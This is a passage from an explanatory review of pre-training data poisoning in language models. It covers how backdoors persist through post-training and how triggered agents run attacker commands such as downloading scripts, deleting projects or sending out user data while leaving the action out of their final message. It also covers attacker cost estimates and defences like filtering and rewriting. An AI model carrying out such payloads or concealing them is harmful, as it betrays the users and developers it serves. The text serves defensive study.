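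After SFT and DPO, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the negative documents also chose it less often than the ordinary model. This fits the idea that whether a behaviour survives depends more on whether post-training contradicts it than on whether it has a trigger, because post-training counteracts bad behaviour but not good behaviour. But the evidence is mixed, since Tice and colleagues also report that other ways of adding negative documents caused a lasting increase in harmful choices. Their documents made up ten times the share of the data that Zhang and colleagues allowed an attacker.

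Biases that models pick up from ordinary text seem to be durable too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models with the same pre-training showed similar cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgement, even after fine-tuning on different instruction data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that post-training kept the internal representations of social stereotypes and only slightly changed their strength. However, these biases come from a huge variety of documents, not from 40 texts that an attacker repeated many times, and instruction data may rarely contradict them.

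The evidence suggests that a planted behaviour fades to the extent that post-training works against it in the situations where it appears. A rare trigger usually helps the attacker because it limits the behaviour to situations that post-training doesn't cover.

This explanation fits the results of Graf and colleagues less clearly. Their fine-tuning data probably contained few conversations that compared Citroen with Renault, but they did not count these conversations. If there were none, the preference must have faded for a more general reason, perhaps because the models learned to give balanced answers or because the new chat format differed from the poison.

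A direct test would be to plant the same preference in two sets of models, so that one set always favours Boeing and the other does so only after a rare string. The two sets would otherwise have the same pre-training, amount of poison and post-training. Researchers could then vary the number of neutral aircraft comparisons in the fine-tuning data. If the hypothesis is right, these comparisons should weaken the unconditional preference much more than the triggered one. None of the studies here ran this test.

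Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test whether backdoors persist by planting harmless ones in large pre-training runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which still work after post-training. Developers could then measure the effect of commercial post-training without extrapolating from a model with 7 billion parameters.

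## Backdoors that make an agent run a command

An agent's output goes to a program that acts on it, so a backdoor's payload can be an action on the user's machine, whereas a chatbot's reply has no effect until someone reads it.

The program around the model, called a harness, gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next one. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that these commands often run with the user's own privileges, so a backdoored agent can do almost anything the user could. Of the paper's three test payloads, one deleted the project the agent was working on, another sent the attacker a record of the user's later commands, and the third gave the attacker remote access. With the last two, the agent could still finish its task and leave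 the extra action out of its final message.

Hu and colleagues chose a payload that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The model only has to learn one fixed line, but the script can do complicated harm, and the attacker can replace it at any time after the model's release.

Earlier researchers planted agent backdoors during fine-tuning. BadAgent, one of the first such attacks, made agents download malware or buy a product the attacker had chosen. It succeeded more than 85% of the time and usually survived further fine-tuning on clean data, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The attack used at most 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments these made up half of the fine-tuning data for the task. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less direct attack, in which the attacker tampers with the environment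 where a developer records an agent's actions for training. Someone who can only publish web pages controls a much smaller share of the training data, and everything they plant must survive the training that turns the model into an agent.

### From web text to a command-line agent

To test whether a backdoor could survive that, Hu and colleagues built the whole pipeline. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, using the Qwen3 designs with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison.

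All the post-training data was clean. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks and half general instructions, plus about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of answers about safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks, with a program checking the models' answers. The researchers ran each poisoned configuration with three random seeds.

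They tested two ways of writing the poison:

- **Demonstrations** show the behaviour. Each document is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. This is the design that Zhang and colleagues used for chat models.
- **Declarations** state the rule as a fact. The document looks like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog or a forum answer, and mentions that the command belongs with the trigger. It contains no conversation to imitate.

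Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical domains and varying the document style. The trigger and the command stayed the same throughout.

They also compared two triggers. One is a rare string, a row of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to leave somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is an ordinary string, a file path containing the name of Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. With this second trigger, the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training, because an employee of the targeted company might set off the backdoor by mentioning such a path in an everyday request. All the paths in the experiments were invented.

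### The results

These are the attack success rates after reinforcement learning. The first three columns of figures give Pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 outputs contained the command. The last column gives the share of all outputs that contained it.

| Poison and trigger | 0.6B, Pass@32 | 1.7B, Pass@32 | 4B, Pass@32 | 4B, per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
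| Declarations, rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Demonstrations, file path | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrations, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pass@32 is not the chance that an agent runs the command when it meets the trigger. If every prompt were alike, about 8% per output would be enough to produce the 92.7%:

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.927)^{1/32} \approx 0.08$$

Because real prompts differ, the true average must be higher than the headline figure. In the per-output results that Hu and colleagues give in an appendix, the agent produced the attacker's command for the file path 50.9% of the time on average, with a range of 37% to 62% across the three training runs. The backdoor is therefore far stronger for the file path than a cautious reader of the headline figure would guess.

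For the rare string, the same calculation gives about 0.35%, and the measured figure is 1.8%. The string's position made little difference. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the request instead of in a quoted message or log, Pass@32 was 12.5%.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor. With declarations and the file path, Pass@32 in the 4B model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This would be expected if post-training mainly weakens behaviours it contradicts, because the practice tasks gave the model no reason to produce the attacker's command, so it was never penalised for doing so.

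A developer who tested the finished model in the usual way would not have noticed the backdoor. After pre-training, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On 300 ordinary command-line tasks, the finished models with declaration poison got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. None of the poisoned models produced the payload on these tasks after post-training. Clean models never produced it, even with a trigger in the prompt.

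### Is the file path really the stronger trigger?

Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary strings are the more dangerous kind of trigger. They are clearly right in one respect, because an attacker who doesn't have to plant the trigger has less to do and one less chance of getting caught.

But the two triggers were tested in different tasks, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% can't be attributed to the triggers alone. The file paths appeared in setup requests, where downloading a script is a natural reply, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as searching log files. A model with a slight tendency to produce the command would produce it much more often in setup requests. Testing the rare string in setup requests and the file paths in log searches would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task.

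The backdoor did generalise well to new paths. After SFT, the 4B model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths that were not in the poison and 92.2% on paths that were.

### Why did stating the rule work better than showing it?

Declarations work better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations look more like the situation in which the agent will encounter the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a habit of replying in a certain way, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. In their view, declarations teach something closer to a fact about the world, and training the model to use a terminal doesn't correct it.

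Earlier work on fine-tuning makes this plausible. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on descriptions of how a chatbot behaves, then tested whether the models behaved that way themselves. The largest GPT-3 model did so 17% of the time when the descriptions were worded in many different ways, compared with about 2% for a model without this training. Without the varied wording, it did no better than that baseline. This may be why the variety of topics and styles matters. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents often, but not always, gives a model what they consider a genuine belief.

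The declarations and demonstrations differed in more than format. The declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so one document per combination of topic and style would give 500,000 declarations but 200,000 demonstrations. At the same number of tokens, the demonstrations would have to be longer or more repetitive. This is unlikely to account for a gap as large as 92.7% against 3.2%.

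It is also unclear whether the models forgot the demonstrations or never learned them. The base models scored near zero, but that may be because the test used a chat format they did not yet know. Testing a base model in one of the formats used in the poisoned data would show whether post-training erased the backdoor.

A backdoor taught through demonstrations can survive post-training, as Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did, but clean data seldom contradicts a gibberish payload. Hu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were trained on tens of thousands of examples in which a user asked for a command and got the right one.

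### Half a million tokens of poison

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of declaration poison. At a rate of 0.0005%, the 4B model's corpus contained 2,500 poisoned documents, or

$$0.000005 \times 100 \text{ billion} = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

This is close to the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable gibberish backdoor. But with the rare string as the trigger, the finished agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of outputs. The researchers trained only one model at this rate.

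The effect is probably real, since about 14 of the 1,000 prompts (1.4%) produced the command, and the same tasks without the trigger never did. At 0.07% per output, about 700 of a million agents that each read the trigger once would produce the command.

The other single runs with the rare string are hard to fit into any pattern:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Pass@32 after reinforcement learning |
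|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

In the 4B model, 50,000 poisoned documents did worse than 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The 1.7B model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, while the three 1.7B models in the main experiment reached at most 9.4%, despite having ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data can explain this difference. The shorter training may have helped, or results may vary this much from run to run.

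The 1.4% figure does not refute the near-constant count, which is a hypothesis about what happens when the corpus grows and the attack stays the same. Hu and colleagues compared different amounts of poison in one corpus, and when they changed the corpus, they also changed the model. Their attack also differs from the gibberish attack in several ways. The payload is an exact command, the documents are about 200 tokens long instead of 1,680, and the test comes after three stages of post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested base models.

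The comparison does show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, covering both triggers and all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. Anthropic had described the original finding as one about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

The number of documents needed for a dependable command backdoor could still be constant, but much higher. If it were the 500,000 of the main experiment, they would make up only 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, whereas an attacker who had to maintain a rate of 0.1% would need 50 million. But even 500,000 documents is a lot to get into a corpus through blog comments. At the inclusion probability of 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try about 385 million pages and post some 13 million comments, compared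 with a few thousand comments for 250 documents.

### Agents that reason and take many steps

The agents in these experiments read one request and wrote one reply, whereas commercial coding agents may work for hours and write out their reasoning before they act.

Syros and colleagues studied agents of this more advanced kind, but their attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model, which gives far more control than posting web pages. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and put the trigger in material that the agent would come across while working. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the payload ran in 84% to 95% of trials on software projects that the model had not seen in training. In tests of one payload with at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the payload never ran on unfamiliar projects but sometimes ran on familiar tasks.

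The poisoned examples had to include reasoning in which the model noticed the trigger and decided to act on it. Without this reasoning, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger. A pre-training attacker can't write the agent's reasoning, so agents that reason may be harder to backdoor through web text. But a model that has learned a declaration as fact might bring it up in its reasoning unprompted. Nobody has yet tested either possibility by giving a model with a pre-training backdoor this kind of post-training.

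The backdoor survived further training. Syros and colleagues used a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage that fine-tuning had done to the models' general performance, and the backdoor's success rate in the smaller model went from 94.8% to 96.2%. Hu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on tasks without the trigger has very little effect on a backdoor.

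### Do larger models keep more of the poison or less?

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted brand preference during fine-tuning. Both studies poisoned pre-training data and trained from scratch, so their disagreement matters for predicting what happens at commercial scale.

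The evidence that success rises with model size is good for one configuration and weak for the others. With declarations and the file path, the worst of the three 4B models (87.9%) beat the best of the 1.7B models (83.5%). With the rare string, the results for different sizes overlap a lot. Demonstrations with the rare string stayed at zero throughout, and the base models with declarations and the file path scored 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from smallest to largest. Both results conflict with Hu and colleagues' statement that success rises with size in every configuration.

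The two studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, so they could measure how much of the effect remained. Hu and colleagues had no base-model scores they could use for this comparison. They suggest that their larger models retained more of the backdoor, but those models may instead have learned it better initially and lost the same share of it as the smaller ones.

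Several other differences could contribute:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Write a command when a trigger appears | Always prefer one brand |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens for every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poison | Up to 500,000 different documents | 40 texts per brand pair, repeated |
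| Measure | The exact command in at least one of 32 outputs | Which of two prepared answers is more probable |
| Post-training | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, mostly aimed at terminal use | SFT on chat and safety data |

The amount of training text probably doesn't explain the results. At a fixed poisoning rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet kept less of the preference. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, models of every size were trained on the same amount.

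The range of model sizes might matter more. Most of the decline that Graf and colleagues found was below 709 million parameters, close to where Hu and colleagues' range begins. The remaining preference rose slightly between Graf and colleagues' two largest models, but chance could explain the rise. The two trends could therefore be parts of one curve that falls and then rises, although there is no particular reason to expect such a curve.

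The measure could also make the upward trend look steeper than it is. A model has to get every token right to produce the command. If the command has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it produces the full command $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. At 0.98 per token, it does so 67% of the time. A modest improvement in memory thus causes a large jump in attack success, which wouldn't happen if the model only had to choose between two prepared answers.

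The most plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from all of their training, including post-training. A larger model would then unlearn more of a planted behaviour that the clean data counteracts, as it may for a one-sided brand preference, but have a stronger backdoor when the clean data doesn't affect the behaviour, as with a trigger. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Better and Worse with Scale*, that larger models were better at ignoring false claims in their prompts but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. This is only an analogy, since prompts don't change a model's parameters, but it shows that greater size can weaken some kinds of influence and strengthen others.

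The effect of declarations may depend on model size in its own way. *Taken out of context* found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions they had trained on, while smaller ones could often recall a description without following it. But *Tell, don't show* (2023) tested how much stated facts sway a model when they conflict with examples, and found that the facts' influence grew only slightly with size.

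Other studies don't settle whether model size matters. The fine-tuning study by Bowen and colleagues also found a stronger effect in larger models on average, but Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference between 4 and 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues, who called the question open, saw a clear effect of size only for prompt theft.

Planting both behaviours, the triggered command and the brand preference, in the same set of models could resolve much of this. Researchers would measure the probability of the command before and after post-training, instead of waiting for it to appear in the model's output. If the command persisted better in larger models while the preference faded, the type of behaviour would be the cause. If both moved in the same direction, the cause would have to be the training or the tests. Even then, extending the result from 4 billion parameters to the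 largest commercial models would be a guess, since Hu and colleagues' trend rests on three sizes.

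## What the attack and its study cost in computing

Hu and colleagues trained models only up to 4 billion parameters because they could not afford larger ones. An attacker avoids this expense because the victim model's developer pays for the training. Studying an attack can therefore take thousands of times more computing than carrying it out. The gap narrows if the attacker needs a surrogate model, though a small one still takes little computing.

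### The cost of one training run

A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU (the type of processor that trains these models), can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Real training runs reach only part of this speed. At 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour gives

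$$0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

The dollar amounts below are based on a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a round number chosen for illustration. At $2, they would be a third lower.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | $90 |
| 1.3B | 52 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 280 | $850 |
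| 4B | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | $5,000 |
| 7B | 100 billion | 4 × 10²¹ | 2,900 | $8,800 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 14,000 | $42,000 |

These estimates agree well with reported training times. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in roughly 9 hours on four H100 machines, which is about 288 GPU-hours at the usual eight GPUs per machine. Hu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model in 4.5 days on 16 H200s, or 1,728 GPU-hours. H200s have more memory than H100s but about the same arithmetic speed.

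The rule underestimates the computing time for the smallest model, which took 422 GPU-hours instead of the predicted 250. Small models often use a GPU less efficiently, and the rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is a larger share of the total in a small model.

If training uses 20 tokens per parameter, then $D = 20N$ and $C \approx 120N^2$. A model ten times as large therefore takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

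### The attacker's bill without a surrogate

An attacker who links a fixed string to a fixed payload needs almost no computing power. A short program on a laptop can produce 250 documents of random tokens.

Poison written by a model costs a little more. The largest declaration attack by Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. If a commercial model's output costs $15 per million tokens, generating these documents would cost about $1,500, and generating the 250 documents in their smallest tests would cost about $0.75.

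Getting the text into the corpus takes labour, accounts and luck but hardly any computing, so the price of GPUs does not protect developers from this kind of attack.

An attacker does not know in advance whether the poison will work. Testing it on a 13-billion-parameter model would cost about $42,000, and the result might not carry over to the victim's model. Attackers can get some of this information for free from published research. Souly and colleagues considered this risk and still published, but withheld code and data that might help attackers. They argued that publishing helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can inspect the data and the model once the attacker can no longer change the poison.

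### The price of a surrogate

Geiping and colleagues estimated that an earlier method of crafting poison with gradients would take more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million images. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four GPU-hours because they could use a model that someone else had already trained and published.

For *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues adapted gradient matching to text and had to train the surrogate models first. They report using 8, 32 and 128 GPU-hours per model for their three model sizes, on A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. All their experiments together took 2,000 GPU-hours.

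The per-model figures must refer to the victims, which trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Training the smallest surrogate on 100 billion tokens in 8 hours would have required about nine times an A100's top speed. Scaling by the number of tokens gives these estimates for the surrogates:

| Model size | Victim, reported | Surrogate's training tokens relative to the victim's | Surrogate, estimated |
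|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 8 A100-hours | 20 times | 160 A100-hours |
| 360M | 32 A100-hours | 4 times | 130 A100-hours |
| 1.4B | 128 A100-hours | 2 times | 260 A100-hours |

The paper gives no separate figure for crafting the poison, but its settings allow a rough estimate. For each secret, the researchers optimised 64 texts of 256 tokens for 200 rounds, or 3.3 million tokens in total. With the largest surrogate, an ordinary training pass over that many tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Taking the gradient of a gradient might triple this, bringing the total to about a quarter of an hour on one A100. If the listed batch size of 64 means that each round averaged over 64 random draws of every text, the total would be about 13 hours. In either case, training the surrogate takes far more computing than using it to craft the poison.

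Training a new surrogate with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would cost about $350 on H100s, which a criminal group or a determined hobbyist could afford. An attacker could also download a public model and pay only for crafting the poison.

Bouaziz and colleagues say they needed a surrogate model trained in a similar setting to the victim, with similar hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and infrastructure. An outsider can't match a commercial model's training setup, because the developer keeps it private. Training a surrogate as large as the victim would also be far more expensive than training a small one, at $42,000 for 13 billion parameters and about $4.2 million for 130 billion, even with only 20 tokens per parameter. The cost is therefore an obstacle only if a small or public surrogate doesn't work. The experiments on transfer between models are too small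 to show whether one does.

### What whole studies cost

A researcher has to pre-train a new model for every combination of size, amount of poison and random seed. The 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Operations for all runs | H100-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 27 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 900 | 0.5% |
| 2B | 27 | 1.5 × 10²² | 10,500 | 6% |
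| 7B | 9 | 5.3 × 10²² | 37,000 | 21% |
| 13B | 9 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 127,000 | 72% |
| Total | 72 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | 100% |

At $3 an hour, the total is about $525,000, and nearly three quarters of that is for the nine largest models. Testing one more amount of poison with three seeds would cost about $127,000 for the 13B model but only $270 for the 600M model. Researchers could therefore use small models to locate the threshold between 100 and 250 documents cheaply.

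The other studies were smaller:

- **Graf and colleagues** report results for 15 poisoned models and one clean model at each of five sizes. Their pre-training comes to about 6,000 H100-hours, or $18,000.
- **Hu and colleagues** trained 36 poisoned and three clean models in their main experiments. Using their reported times, pre-training took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $112,000.
- **Zhang and colleagues** planned to release poisoned models from 35 pre-training runs, seven for each of five sizes. On H100s, these runs would take about 43,000 hours and cost $128,000.

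The actual bills were higher, because these estimates leave out failed runs, evaluation and staff.

Zhang and colleagues report about $1.75 \times 10^{23}$ operations for all their experiments, nearly three times the $6.1 \times 10^{22}$ that the rule gives for the 35 runs. They also report 35% utilisation, and $6.1 \times 10^{22} / 0.35$ is almost exactly $1.75 \times 10^{23}$. Their figure is therefore probably the number of operations the GPUs could have done at full speed in the time the runs took, rather than the number they actually did.

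Post-training takes much less computing than pre-training. For the 4B model of Hu and colleagues, all three stages of post-training together took about 100 GPU-hours, 6% of the time for pre-training. Once someone has published a poisoned base model, others can test a new post-training recipe on it for about $300. The 105 checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues plan to release would therefore be valuable, because they include every model before and after post-training.

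### Shortcuts and what they can hide

Small models save the most money, but their results can be misleading about both the attack and its side effects. A small model may show no backdoor because it can't yet perform the payload, as may have happened with the jailbreak attack by Zhang and colleagues. General damage also depends on model size. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, poisoning raised perplexity more in larger models, and the rise increased faster with the poisoning rate, so a developer can't safely estimate the damage to a large model from results on a small one.

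Shortened training has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 5% of the tokens in the full OLMo run. Training on all of them would have raised the cost of a single 7B model from about $8,800 to $175,000. They shortened the learning-rate schedule to match, so the learning rate still fell to its final low value. This is better than stopping a long run early, while the learning rate is still high. But a short run gives a backdoor less time to fade. It can also make the claim that poison does no harm look stronger than it is, because a briefly trained model has fewer abilities to lose. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute their models' modest scores on some benchmarks to short training.

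Another way to save money is to start from a public checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model for 300 batches takes about 18 H100-hours, compared with about 8,600 for the full run. This works properly only if the developer has published the optimiser's internal state as well as the parameters, as Pythia's developers did, so that training can continue as though it had never stopped.

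A resumed run reproduces the training procedure faithfully, but the poison has to fit into a short stretch of training. Souly and colleagues used poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5% in these runs, at least 600 times the rate for 250 documents in their 13B model's training data, so the model had little time to forget one poisoned passage before training on the next. These experiments are good evidence about how the amount and arrangement of poison affect learning, but poor evidence about how many documents an attacker would need on the open web.

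Fine-tuning takes even less computing. If the examples average 500 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of them takes about two GPU-hours, so researchers can repeat each test several times. But Zhang and colleagues warn that training a model from scratch may work quite differently from fine-tuning a finished one.

Souly and colleagues found support for this warning when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after thousands of harmless examples. The harmless examples had apparently made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. If a little clean training can change the number of poisoned examples needed, there is little reason to expect that number to be the same in pre-training as in fine-tuning.

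The fine-tuning method may matter too. Commercial services often train only a small set of added parameters, and Souly and colleagues suspect that this happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If so, the backdoor would sit in relatively few parameters, which might explain why a little further training weakened it so much.

Using one random seed instead of the usual three cuts the cost by two-thirds, but a lucky or unlucky run can then look like a trend. Hu and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates with one 4B run each and compared them with one of their three runs at 0.1%. With the rare-string trigger, Pass@32 fell 25-fold, from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. But the 0.1% run they used was the best of the three. Compared with the worst, which scored 3.8%, the drop would have been less than fivefold. Two more seeds at the lower rate would have cost about $10,000.

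### Why nobody outside the companies tests production models

Training a commercial model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations and cost about $12.5 million at the assumed price. Nine runs, the number Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, would cost more than $110 million. Few public research groups could spend that on models they would never release. Commercial developers could afford it more easily, but they would have to divert GPUs from their products.

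Some gaps in the evidence are not due to cost. For example, the studies do not test 250 documents in a small model trained on several hundred tokens per parameter. For a 600-million-parameter model, 500 tokens per parameter means 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 750 H100-hours, and even if the true figure is twice that, a run would cost less than $5,000, which a group that can afford any of the studies above could also afford.

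Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of the largest models plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs and publish the results. Such a backdoor might make the model answer a secret string with a meaningless word. Researchers call planted test data of this kind a canary. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including the technical report on Google's PaLM 2 model.

The extra computing costs almost nothing, because the developer is training the model anyway. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on 250 more documents of 1,680 tokens each would take one H100 about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

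A developer could also replace many training runs with one by planting dozens of backdoors with different triggers, varying the number of documents per trigger, and testing which ones work before and after post-training. Strings that never appeared in the training data would serve as controls, so the developer would not need to train a separate clean model. Using several triggers for each number of documents would show how much the results vary, although all the results would still come from a single training run.

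One weakness of this design is that the backdoors might affect one another, for example if learning the first few teaches the model that odd strings have special meanings. Planting later ones would then take fewer documents than a lone attacker would need. The developer would also have to keep the triggers secret, since users who found them could activate the backdoors and publish the results, which might end up in the next model's training data.

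The harmless payload is also a limitation, because safety training isn't designed to discourage a meaningless word. A canary might therefore survive training that would remove a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers. Developers could partly correct for this by choosing a harmless behaviour that their post-training does discourage, such as answering in the wrong language.

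## Finding and removing pre-training backdoors

A developer who plants a canary knows its trigger and can look up the documents that contain it, but doesn't know the trigger or payload of a backdoor planted by an outsider. Defences can act on the training data, the trained model, or the software that carries out the model's output.

### Filters for documents and comments

Deduplication removes text that occurs more than once in a corpus. It should work against an attacker who posts the same few texts many times, but only if the program compares short passages. Graf and colleagues tried a filter that compares whole documents, and it did not change how many inserted comments survived, because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents. Comparing passages would do little against the poisoned documents of Hu and colleagues, because a language model wrote each one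 separately.

Perplexity filters remove improbable text, such as random characters, but averaging over a whole page can hide a short insertion. Suppose a page has 1,000 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3, or a perplexity of about 20. Adding 50 random tokens with a loss of 10 each raises the average loss to 3.33 and the perplexity to only 28. On their own, the 50 tokens have a perplexity of about 22,000. A filter that scores short passages would catch many more of these insertions, but it would also flag serial numbers, tables and program code.

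Toxicity filters can remove poison that contains abuse, but they miss poison that expresses a brand preference or contains a download command, because that text isn't abusive. Declaration poison reads like ordinary documentation and, as Hu and colleagues point out, has no chat template for a filter to detect.

User comments are easier to identify than poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments when they extract a page's text, or filter them separately. Only 3.4% of the pages the team scanned had comments, so stripping them would remove little text. This would not catch poison on wikis or forums, where users write the main content, or on sites the attacker owns.

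Developers could also give less weight to sources that let anyone post. If they sampled such pages at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned pages. Conversely, a developer who repeats a trusted source several times in training repeats any poison in it. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. They did not test any of these measures.

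Changes to website software could also help prevent poisoning. WordPress runs about 79% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comment forms that need no account, and its default settings allow anonymous comments. Changing those defaults could therefore close most of these forms to anonymous comments, at least on sites that install the update.

### Rewriting web text

Graf and colleagues tested what happens to poison when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed all the filters, using at least 257 pages for each kind. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

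| Poison | What the researchers looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the preceding text | A word-for-word copy | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better | The claim | 65.3% |

An attacker who needs 250 gibberish documents in the rewritten corpus would have to get about 21,000 past the other filters ($250/0.012$). For the harmful answers, rewriting usually removed the trigger but left the harmful content in the corpus. Removing the trigger breaks the link between the trigger and the content that a backdoor depends on.

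Rewriting is much weaker against claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them. Declarations may survive for the same reason, since a model that paraphrases technical documentation should keep file paths and commands intact. Graf and colleagues did not test this kind of poison or train models on the rewritten pages. The protection also disappears if the developer trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones.

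### The base-rate problem

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A detector finds all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean documents. The developer then has a pile of about a million clean documents with the poison somewhere among them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{250}{250 + 0.001 \times 10^9} \approx 0.025\%$$

Only one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. For at least half of them to be poisoned, the detector would have to make no more than one false alarm per four million clean documents.

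How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them removes 0.1% of the corpus, which is a small loss unless the false alarms are concentrated in something valuable, such as code or a rare language. How well deletion protects the model depends on the share of the poisoned documents that the detector finds. If it finds 90%, the attacker needs to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through, and if it finds 99%, the attacker needs 25,000.

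False alarms are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place. At one minute per document, reading all the flagged documents would take one person about eight years. A second detector with the same error rate could cut the number of wrongly flagged documents from a million to 1,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but both would probably flag the same odd documents.

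Real detectors can do badly even on much smaller collections. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) used language models to look for a backdoor attack on agents. Even after repeated improvements to the prompt, their precision was only 4.5%, or about 21 false alarms for every correct one.

### Poison that does nothing on its own

A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and checking for bad behaviour. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed that this test can fail, because some poison takes effect only when mixed with clean data.

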